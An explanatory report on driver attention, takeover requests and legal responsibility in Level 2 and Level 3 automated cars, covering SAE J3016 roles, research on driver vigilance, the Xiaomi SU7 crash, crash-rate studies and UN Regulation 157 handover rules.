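# Driver attention, handover and legal responsibility in partially automated cars

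## Who is driving at Level 2 and at Level 3

Partially automated cars steer, brake and accelerate themselves on some roads, but they still depend on a person in the driver's seat. In most of them, that person must watch the road constantly and correct the car when it makes a mistake. In a much smaller number, the person may look away, for instance to watch a film, but must take the wheel back when the car signals. After a crash in either kind of car, people need to establish whether the person was fit to take over and, if not, who is responsible for the harm.

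The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International, an engineers' association that publishes standards for the vehicle industry. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines six levels, from Level 0, which has no automation, to Level 5, at which a car could drive itself anywhere a typically skilled person can. The US Department of Transportation and the United Nations have both adopted these levels, according to *Levels of Automation* by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's trade body. The 2021 edition of J3016 is still current, although the iTeh Standards catalogue entry *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* lists the technically equivalent ISO text as due for revision.

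### The parts of the driving task

SAE International divides driving into tasks that a person and a machine can share. These include steering, controlling speed, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users. They also include watching for objects and events and responding to them, as when a driver or system detects and recognises a pedestrian, then brakes. Choosing the destination and route falls outside these tasks.

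Fallback is the separate job of acting when the system fails or when the car reaches the edge of its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which the system is designed to work). Either a person or the system has to do this job, and a system can drive well without being able to do it. SAE International gives the example of a car that handles motorway traffic jams by itself until it reaches a crash scene, where a person has to steer around the wreckage.

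| Part of driving | Level 2 | Level 3, while engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | Car | Car |
| Watching for hazards and responding | Driver, with partial help from the car | Car |
| Keeping the system inside its design domain | Driver | Car |
| Fallback | Driver, immediately | Person in the driver's seat, after a request or an evident vehicle failure |

The top row is the same at both levels, so the two are easy to confuse from the driver's seat. On a clear motorway both cars hold their lane and their distance from the vehicle ahead, and the person in the seat cannot tell from the car's motion which one they are in. The levels differ in the second row. A Level 2 system detects some hazards but cannot recognise or respond to others, so the driver has to watch for the rest. The driver does not have to stare at the road constantly to do this. SAE International accepts that people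 in ordinary cars look at the road intermittently, and glance away to tune a radio or adjust the heating, while still driving competently.

Makers design every Level 3 system to monitor its own limits and prevent use outside them, but Level 2 systems need not do this (third row). A driver may therefore be able to switch on a Level 2 system outside its limits, and under J3016 the driver decides whether to do so.

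At Level 3, SAE International calls the person a "fallback-ready user" rather than a driver. This user must be qualified and able to drive, and receptive to a signal. Being receptive requires less than monitoring, since a person can notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without listening for it. The user should feel and respond to a burst front tyre that pulls the car hard to the left, but is not expected to notice if the glass drops out of a side mirror.

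Automation levels apply to individual features rather than to whole cars. One car may offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2 and a traffic-jam system at Level 3, so the duties of the person at the wheel can change several times during a single trip. Crash investigators therefore have to establish which feature was engaged at the time of the crash before asking who was at fault.

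### When looking away is a breach

A Level 2 driver who reads a phone has stopped doing part of the driving, even if the car is coping well. With Level 3 engaged, a person may read a phone and still be within their role until the car issues a takeover request or something plainly breaks. German law reflects this distinction. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that people there may watch a film or read a book at Level 3 in slow traffic, at up to 60 or 95 km/h. The permission does not extend to sleep. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 user who has "improperly fallen asleep" and who still holds the role of fallback-ready user but cannot perform it.

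As the sleeper shows, a person's role in J3016 is the part the design expects them to play, whatever they actually do. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, though a neglectful one. The manufacturer likewise assigns a level according to what it designed the feature to do, so a Level 2 system remains Level 2 even if it goes for months without needing a correction. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify the assigned level from outside.

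Manufacturers and journalists now use marketing terms such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" for the more capable driver-assistance systems. J3016 has no such levels, and SAE International rejects fractional and qualified levels because they blur the division of roles. A person using a "2++" system has all the duties of a Level 2 driver.

J3016 does not assign liability. SAE International describes its levels as "technical rather than legal" and warns that words like "driver" and "operator" may have different meanings in law. It largely took the levels from a 2013 study of the legal consequences of automation by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, and added a sixth. A legislature can use the levels in a statute, and a court can treat the assigned role as evidence of what a careful person would have done, but the duty has to come from traffic law or the law of civil wrongs. A Level 2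 label can count as evidence against both the driver and the maker, because the maker uses it to tell the driver to watch the road and thereby concedes that it knew the system needed watching.

### Requested and unrequested handovers

In a handover, control passes from the car to the person. This can happen with or without a signal from the car, and the two cases put very different demands on the person.

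In a requested handover, the car issues a takeover request, known in SAE International's terminology as a "request to intervene" and in several laws as a "transition demand". At Level 3 the sequence is roughly as follows. The system detects a fault or determines that it is about to leave its design domain. It alerts the person and keeps driving for at least several seconds, perhaps while slowing down. The person takes over, and the system disengages. If nobody takes over, the car may carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. J3016 does not guarantee that the outcome will be safe. A Level 3 car may be able to pull onto an empty hard shoulder, but on a road without one it may simply stop in its lane. UN Regulation 157, the international approval rule for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, sets stricter requirements for this situation.

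In an unrequested handover, the person has to notice that they need to take over. This is usual at Level 2, where the danger is often a silent failure, meaning an error or limit that the car does not announce and only a watching driver can catch. For example, the car may fail to recognise an obstacle and keep going. Even when a driver-support system announces a failure, the driver may have no time to spare. SAE International describes a lane-keeping feature that disengages when its camera fails. The warning message appears at the same moment, and the driver must steer at once.

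At Level 3, the person must still take over if a tyre bursts or a suspension part breaks, whether or not the car raises an alert, because the automated system may not be monitoring those components.

The time budget is the time from a takeover request, or from the moment a hazard becomes visible, to the crash or system limit. The carmaker has considerable influence over its length when the handover is requested. Without a request, it depends on the car's speed and what lies ahead, and a driver who is looking elsewhere loses some of it before realizing they need to act.

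### Four legal terms

Suppose a Level 2 car drifts towards a barrier while its driver reads a message, and the driver and a passenger are hurt. Most of their lawyers' arguments would involve four ideas from civil law. The details vary between countries and between American states.

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. An injured passenger has a simple case against a Level 2 driver who was not watching the road, because a reasonable driver would have been. At Level 3, the passenger would need to prove more, such as that the driver ignored a takeover request.

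A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes it unreasonably dangerous, including when people misuse it in ways the maker could foresee. In many places the claimant has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the injury, not that the maker was careless. So if a carmaker could foresee that drivers would stop watching the road, a driver's lapse does not by itself defeat the claim.

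A maker can be liable for failure to warn, even if the product is sound, when users did not learn of a non-obvious danger. The claimant usually has to show that a proper warning would have made a difference. Owner's manuals contain many such warnings, but lawyers can argue about whether a warning on a page few owners read was adequate, particularly if the advertising gave a different impression.

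Comparative fault divides responsibility for a loss by percentage among those who caused it. If a jury values an injured driver's loss at $1 million and finds the driver 60 percent responsible and the carmaker 40 percent, the carmaker owes the driver $400,000. Some American states would award that driver nothing, because they bar claimants whose share of the fault reaches or exceeds half.

### What is on sale at the end of 2026

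Hands-free Level 2 systems are spreading to cheaper cars. The driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported in December that Ford plans to offer a hands-free system on an electric pickup priced at $28,350. In Germany, BMW charges €1,450 for its hands-off, eyes-on option on the iX3, according to BMWBLOG. BMW's Level 3 option cost €6,000.

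Level 3, by contrast, has become less available in Europe and the United States. Mercedes-Benz had sold a Level 3 system called Drive Pilot on the S-Class and the electric EQS, and TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* describes it as the only Level 3 product ever available to American drivers. Mercedes told Carscoops that the system worked at up to 95 km/h in Germany but only 60 km/h in the United States, where, WardsAuto reported, Mercedes also confined it to California and Nevada. Mercedes presented a revised S-Class without Drive Pilot on 29 January 2026, the date of its press kit, *The new S-Class* (2026). Consumer Reports confirms that buyers cannot currently get the system.

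Mercedes attributed the change to US regulations, which differ from state to state, and to a reassessment of the system's value to customers. TechSpot also cites rising costs and supplier problems. The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, is a Level 2 system that assists the driver from starting point to destination. It covers far more of a journey than Drive Pilot did, but the driver has to supervise throughout. Walford (2026), in the November issue of *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported that an early-access programme was due to begin in selected Californian cities in December 2026.

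SAE International distinguishes driving from legal responsibility for it, but WardsAuto describes Level 3 as the level at which the vehicle "assumes legal responsibility" for driving. Mercedes promised to accept liability while Drive Pilot was engaged, but the definition of Level 3 does not require this.

BMW followed Mercedes within weeks in dropping Level 3. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* had announced the system, Personal Pilot L3, which was introduced in 2024 for motorway driving at up to 60 km/h. In February, electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that the option would disappear with the April facelift of the 7 Series because it was expensive and useful in few situations. The news came from the trade paper Automobilwoche, which cited a company spokesperson, according to heise. *BMW's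 L3 Retreat* (2026), by the consultancy TechInsights, is harsher, arguing that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the handover problem. That is an outside judgement, whereas the explanations attributed to the two makers are mostly about money, usefulness and regulation.

In February, heise listed the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS as the only cars offering Level 3 in Germany. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reports that both makers have stopped offering it for the time being. Private buyers in Europe and the United States therefore appear to have no new Level 3 car to order, though the ones already sold are still on the road. Honda preceded both companies with a traffic-jam system on the Legend saloon in 2021, but it leased only about a hundred of these cars, all in Japan.

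China is moving towards Level 3, mostly through supervised pilots so far. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved one Changan model and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand for pilot use on designated roads in Chongqing and Beijing. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the ministry announced a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving systems in August 2026. In October, Volkswagen had only just received a permit for road trials and data collection in Hefei, according to Vimal (2026), in *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China*. The company hopes to deliver cars in 2027, according to Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*. Carscoops' July headline, *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* (2026), wrongly suggests that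 customers already had the system.

General Motors is the main American carmaker still working towards eyes-off driving in privately owned cars. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, reported that the company will start with the Escalade IQ, then extend the system to its large petrol SUVs and light pickups, and later to crossovers. GM has given no date for the wider rollout.

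## Why drivers stop watching when a Level 2 system steers

A Level 2 driver's main remaining job is to watch for mistakes, and on a good motorway the car may go for hours without making one. People do this kind of job badly, and they get worse at it in a fairly predictable way. With little to detect, their vigilance (the ability to keep noticing rare signals) falls. Each uneventful kilometre also gives them reason to trust the system, and once they trust it, looking at a phone seems harmless. While they look at the phone, they lose track of the surrounding traffic, so when the car does make a mistake they have more to work out before acting.

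Some drivers place a lot of trust in Level 2 systems, including the three below. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found that 53 percent of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise felt comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The figure was 42 percent for Tesla's Autopilot and 12 percent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

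### Lessons from the control room

Psychologists described the problem long before cars could steer themselves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to check that the machine is working, even though it was installed because it does the job better than the operator.

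Bainbridge cited laboratory studies going back to 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge therefore called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible" and wanted alarms to do it, which left open who would notice a broken alarm. The half-hour figure does not apply directly to driving, because a driver sees much more happening through a windscreen than someone watching a dial that never moves.

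Bainbridge observed that operators often came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Without that time, anyone who had to act quickly would be acting on minimal information. A driver looking up from a phone is in the same position, with a few seconds to catch up. Bainbridge thought it unreasonable to rely on people to handle failures that unfold within seconds. The response had to be automatic, and if engineers could not achieve that and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

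Researchers now describe a driver who has stopped monitoring the road as "out of the loop". Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, connect the idea to a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, who linked automation to a loss of situation awareness (roughly, a person's grasp of what is happening around them). They also quote later definitions by Natasha Merat and colleagues. A driver who is steering and monitoring the road is in the loop. One who monitors without steering is "on the loop", and a hands-free Level 2 system is supposed to keep drivers in this state. A driver who has stopped monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. Merat and colleagues treat these states as points on a scale, since attention rarely stops all at once.

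The pattern also occurs outside driving. In a meta-analysis of 18 studies, mostly from aviation and process control, more automation improved routine performance but left operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when something failed.

### A month with the system on

For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent each of 29 Boston-area drivers a Volvo S90 for four weeks and filmed them. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel. Analysts coded the video for activities that occupied both the eyes and the hands, such as handling a phone, using the car's screen, eating or grooming. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table gives the percentage of time drivers spent on these activities on motorway-type roads.

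| Group | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist | Hours on Pilot Assist, first and second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 | 18.0 and 7.9 |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, and more distracted later. This pattern is consistent with growing trust, but it is based on very little driving. Group B's 24.7 percent comes from a total of about 36 minutes of driving by ten people, so one long distraction could change it. Weighted by hours, both groups were slightly less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it over the whole month. Group A's rise in hands-off driving with the system on, from 0.5 to 6.2 percent of the time, was statistically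 significant.

Group C provides better evidence, with nearly 26 hours on Pilot Assist. These drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start, roughly twice as much as when they drove manually. They also did more motorway driving than the other groups, and their training stressed the system's benefits, whereas groups A and B had heard more about its limits. These differences had nothing to do with the software, and any of them might explain the gap. Brief lapses matter too. Reaching for a phone took up less than half a percent of driving time in every group, but it was the lapse behind the Florida lawsuit Benavides v. Tesla.

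Automated steering seems to reduce drivers' attention more than automated speed control does. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* summarises an earlier trial in which people using Pilot Assist were more likely to take both hands off the wheel than people driving manually, while people using adaptive cruise control alone were not. But drivers of a Range Rover Evoque looked at or picked up their phones more when using adaptive cruise control, and this increased as they got used to it.

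*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) reports data from more than 100 Mercedes test vehicles, which their drivers also used for commuting and leisure. Glances inside the car shortened as speed rose and lengthened when lane centring was on. Drivers apparently look away for longer when it feels less risky, and steering assistance reduces that sense of risk. Test-vehicle drivers who work for a carmaker may know their systems unusually well.

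Drivers also learn how inattentive a system lets them be. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports on 14 first-time users of partial automation who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot. The car gave 3,858 attention warnings, about half while the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent, while the escalated warnings that follow an unanswered reminder fell by 64 percent. The drivers had learned to respond in time but had not become more attentive. In the seconds around each reminder, they looked away and let go of the wheel more than before.

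Drivers still catch many problems unprompted. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected clips of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. About two thirds of the clips involved factory-fitted systems, and the rest involved openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add themselves. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged.

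Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They measured time-to-collision, the time until impact if both vehicles held their speeds. In 78.5 percent of cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its minimum on average about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. This doesn't necessarily mean that they took over badly, because braking takes time to widen the gap, but a driver who intervenes late can run out of room while already braking. The dataset includes only disengagements, so it can't be used to estimate how often drivers should have stepped in and did not.

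### Why a reliable system can be harder to supervise

Drivers are most likely to miss a silent failure, in which the car gives no signal. For example, the vehicle ahead may change lanes and reveal a stopped car that the system does not recognise. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board, covers two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise and stationary vehicles. Pipkorn and colleagues use "silent failure" only for malfunctions, not for limits that the maker has declared, perhaps in the manual. The distinction could matter legally, but in both cases the driver has the same few seconds to notice that the car is doing nothing.

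Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, which Bainbridge called camouflage. For example, a lane-centring system that steers against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre would hide that pull from a driver who might otherwise feel it through the wheel. By the time the system can no longer compensate, the fault has grown. Bainbridge recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

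A driver whose system wanders out of lane every few kilometres learns where it is weak and keeps both hands ready. As the system improves, the driver gets less of this practice, and the first serious error may come after months of faultless driving. People often respond poorly to that first error, a pattern that researchers in aviation and other fields call the "first-failure effect".

The rate of crashes from system errors is the rate of errors multiplied by the share that drivers miss. If a system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 kilometres and its driver misses 1 percent of them, it crashes once every 100,000 kilometres. If an improved version makes one error every 10,000 kilometres but its more relaxed driver misses 10 percent, the crash rate is the same. If the driver misses more than 10 percent, the improved version crashes more often. These figures are invented, and real drivers'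 attention may not decline so steeply, but counting a system's errors is not enough to establish whether it is safer.

Bainbridge advised against adding artificial errors to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting the machine. She also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training, but car buyers usually get only a manual.

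### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

A driver whose eyes are on the road may still fail to react to what is there. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this on a Swedish track with 106 Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automation. Each person spent half an hour supervising a car that followed another vehicle almost perfectly at up to 70 km/h. The vehicle in front then swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, revealing it about three seconds ahead.

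In the opening experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions and no reminders to pay attention, and the test car braked for the obstacle by itself. The drivers' attention soon declined. Eleven looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time. One gazed at the centre of the steering wheel for nearly 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only six drivers steered, five of them after the car had begun to brake.

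For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. They received reminders when they looked away too long, and 60 of them had training, including videos, which explained that the car could not detect objects in the road. The reminders made drivers watch the road more. From 15 to 10 seconds before the obstacle, they had their eyes on the road 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in the first experiment. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the obstacle.

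Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 trained drivers with that requirement crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it, a difference well within chance. An earlier mistake by the car did not make drivers more alert either. For sixteen drivers, the car drifted slowly into the next lane halfway through, and six of them did not intervene. Five of the sixteen later hit the rubbish bag.

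Victor and colleagues attributed the crashes to expectation. These drivers saw the obstacle but wrongly predicted that the car would deal with it. One had been about to steer around the bag but held back, thinking the car would do so. Pipkorn and colleagues later used video of the same 76 drivers to time each reaction. Those who crashed generally reacted later at every stage, from the first look of surprise to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel. Everyone who crashed had reported high trust in the car.

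The drivers rated their trust after the event, so those who had just hit a balloon car might well have explained it by saying they had trusted the system. Test staff also sat in the back seat, and some drivers remarked that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous, so the 28 percent figure does not estimate what would happen on a public road. Gaze did matter, since 38 percent of the trained drivers who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who did not crash. But the experiment shows that looking at the road is not enough to prevent a crash. That is a problem for eye-tracking cameras, which would have classed many of the drivers who crashed as attentive.

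*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, also found that automation delayed drivers' response to a hazard but had no consistent effect on when they first looked at it. The paper suggests that the one significant difference in first looks was a fluke. Drivers using the Level 2 system made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than manual drivers and had less time left before a collision. Manual drivers mostly acted before a hazard developed.

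Victor and colleagues thought carmakers could either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. Some Level 2 designs partly take the second approach by letting the driver steer without switching the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners. It compares Ford and Nissan systems that stay on when the driver adjusts the steering with General Motors and Tesla systems that stop centring the car when the driver does so. A survey records what owners believe they do, so it is weaker evidence than film of them driving.

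### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

A late warning can be little better than none. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui, eastern China, killing the three university students inside. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), which manages speed, lane changes and slip roads but leaves the driver responsible. Shen reported for Jiemian that roadworks had closed part of the road and traffic had to divert into a lane on the opposite side.

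Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data. The version below combines the entries that Shine and Carscoops reproduced.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA active at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Obstacle alert; the car begins to slow |
| About 1 second later | Driver takes over, steers 22 degrees left and applies 31 percent braking |
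| About 2 seconds after the alert | Driver steers 1 degree right and applies 38 percent braking |
| About 3 to 4 seconds after the alert | Car hits the barrier at an estimated 97 km/h |

Reports differ on how much time passed between the alert and the crash. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) gives no more than three seconds, while KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that the driver took over within a second and the car crashed three seconds after that.

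Either way, an ordinary driver would not have had time to stop. At 116 km/h a car covers about 32 metres a second, so the barrier was less than 100 metres away at the alert if the interval was three seconds, and less than 130 metres away if it was four. TechNode cites 2.3 seconds, from the US road safety regulator, as an average response to an imminent alert. A driver with that response time would travel 74 metres before braking. An emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared (hard braking on a dry road) would take about another 65 metres, for a total of about 139. The SU7's driver responded in less than half the average time. Full braking from that moment would have stopped the car about 97 metres after the alert, which might just have been enough, but the recorded braking was well short of full.

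A more watchful driver might have avoided the barrier if the roadworks were visible early enough at night and at that speed. The two earlier alerts suggest that the driver's attention or grip had lapsed at times, but the later one came more than seven minutes before the crash. NOA had been on for only 17 minutes. The published entries do not show where the driver was looking when the obstacle alert sounded. They come from the manufacturer, which had a reputation to protect, and the local authorities opened a separate investigation.

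### Crash rates

The available data show neither the rise in crashes that one might expect if Level 2 systems made drivers dangerously inattentive nor the fall that some carmakers have advertised.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared police-reported crashes in 17 American states for Nissan Rogues and BMWs with and without Level 2 systems. The analysis focused on rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorway-type roads, where the systems would be most likely to help. BMWs with the Level 2 package crashed no less often than those with only lane departure prevention, which nudges the car back when it starts to leave its lane. Nissans with ProPILOT Assist crashed less often on these roads, but they also crashed less often on roads with limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would seldom have had the system on. Something else about the cars or their owners therefore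 probably accounts for much of the difference.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. Cicchino describes earlier work by the Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, on the same Nissan and BMW models. Nissans with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and adding Level 2 automation brought no further reduction. Claims were 13 percent lower for BMWs with emergency braking alone and 25 percent lower for those that also had adaptive cruise control, but the second group had a more capable emergency braking system. Adding lane centring made no difference. IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024).

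Studies of two better-known systems are no more encouraging. One found no meaningful difference in crash risk between General Motors vehicles with and without Super Cruise. In the other, a researcher adjusted Tesla's own figures to account for drivers using Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. After the adjustment, the difference in crash rates between driving with and without Autopilot was smaller than Tesla had reported.

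Level 2 may have few crashes left to prevent. Emergency braking already cuts rear-end crashes by up to half, and interstates carried 26 percent of American mileage in 2021 but only 10 percent of crashes. With so few crashes, a moderate increase would also be hard to detect. Cicchino's data recorded whether a car had the system but not whether it was on at the time of the crash. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019 and required hands on the wheel, so the results provide little evidence about the hands-free systems now on sale.

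Level 2 may also do both good and harm. In a study of Cadillac drivers that Cicchino cites, hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than during manual driving or cruise control in similar conditions. A car that keeps a steady distance may well spare its driver many small emergencies but leave the driver slower to respond to a rare large one. If both effects occur, overall crash rates could stay flat.

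## How a Level 3 car hands control back, and how long people take

When a Level 3 car signals the person in the driver's seat to take over, they may have been watching a film for half an hour and know nothing about the traffic around them. They have to get ready to drive before the time allowed for the handover runs out.

### From the request to stable control

Suppose the driver is watching a film when the car detects a lane closure it cannot handle and issues a takeover request. The driver looks up, puts their hands on the wheel and a foot over the pedals, and works out where the lane ends, how fast the other traffic is moving, and whether the next lane is free. Then they brake or change lanes. They may then need a while to settle into a steady speed and lane position. These steps overlap, and a driver can have a hand on the wheel before they understand the situation.

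Researchers disagree about where in this sequence takeover time ends. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject. The usual definition, from the international standard ISO 21959, is the time from the request to the start of manual driving. Some studies end the measurement when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button for manual mode. The review ends it only at the first conscious steering or braking, which researchers usually infer from a steering wheel turned more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 percent of the way.

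The choice matters because a hand on the wheel is poor evidence of readiness. Two studies in the review found that the time drivers take to get into position hardly varies between takeover scenarios, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. Drivers take longer to understand a more complex scene. In the track test by Victor and colleagues, drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often as those who did not. The 2-degree threshold also has a weakness, since a startled driver who jerks the wheel will exceed it.

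Takeover time also doesn't measure how well the person drives next, which researchers call takeover quality. A driver who brakes hard after one second has a short takeover time but may cause a rear-end collision. Liang, Calvert and van Lint collected 38 indicators of how takeovers turn out and found no accepted standard among them. Even a single indicator can be ambiguous. One study treats a long minimum time-to-collision as a sign of a good takeover, but according to another, this is a problem because drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly.

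### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 sets approval rules for this sequence in Level 3 systems on motorways. The UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* lists 57 parties, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States or China. The regulation covers roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. It sets requirements for the car but leaves the question of who is responsible while the system is driving to national law.

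When the regulation took effect in January 2021, it limited these systems to 60 km/h. The current version, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises four later supplements, on matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes, and mentions no change to the handover timings.

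How much notice a driver gets depends on whether the event is known in advance. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the route, the car must issue the takeover request early enough to stop before the exit if nobody takes over. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, and no minimum notice applies. The same rule applies to any failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation's requirements.

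Every takeover request must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. Within 4 seconds, the warning must escalate and, if the car is moving, include something the driver can feel. The car must also suspend films, games and other distractions on its own screens as soon as it issues the request, but this doesn't stop a film playing on the driver's phone.

The car keeps driving after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before doing so, unless the vehicle or its automated system has suffered a severe failure. The car must stop in the safest place it can reach, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

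The 10 seconds are the shortest time the car must normally wait before it starts to stop, but the driver isn't guaranteed that long, because an obstacle may be closer. The regulation therefore requires the car to keep avoiding collisions during the handover. It must be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, and to brake as hard as necessary if a crash is imminent.

The car must also check that someone is available to take over. It must issue a takeover request if the person unbuckles their seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It also checks for signs of availability, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If fewer than two of these have confirmed in the past 30 seconds that the person is available, the car gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. It then waits at least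 10 seconds before it begins to stop, so a car could drive on for 55 seconds after its occupant lost consciousness, covering almost 2 kilometres at 130 km/h. Makers may shorten the 30-second and 15-second intervals.

A person absorbed in a book can pass these checks, because being available only means being able to respond. The rules for completing a takeover are stricter. The person can switch the system off with its dedicated control while steering, turn the wheel firmly enough to override it, or brake or accelerate while holding the wheel. Once a request is under way, taking hold of the wheel is enough, provided the car confirms that the person is attentive by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors, or that their head movements are directed at driving. This check is better than accepting a touch alone, although some drivers in Victor and colleagues' track test looked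 at the obstacle and still hit it.

If the driver brakes without holding the steering wheel, the car slows and issues a takeover request, but the system keeps steering. After the driver takes over, the car must not switch automatically to a Level 2 mode, which would leave the driver unsure how much of the driving was theirs. The car may reduce its steering support gradually to help the driver get used to the wheel, and emergency braking stays on.

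Carmakers may soon have a second route to approval. In June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal under which Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane-keeping systems approved under those rules.

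### How long people take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, is the largest collection of takeover times. Liang, Calvert and van Lint report that the mean times in it ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds.

The average takeover time of less than three seconds is well within the 10-second wait, but it is an average of group averages. Martens and Zhang (2020), who co-wrote the meta-analysis, warned in their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual participants could have been much slower than their group's mean. They described collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times. That distribution typically has a long tail of slow responses, so a car designed around the average would give too little time to the people most likely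 to crash. The mean and the spread also rise together, so conditions that slow people down tend to make their responses less predictable too.

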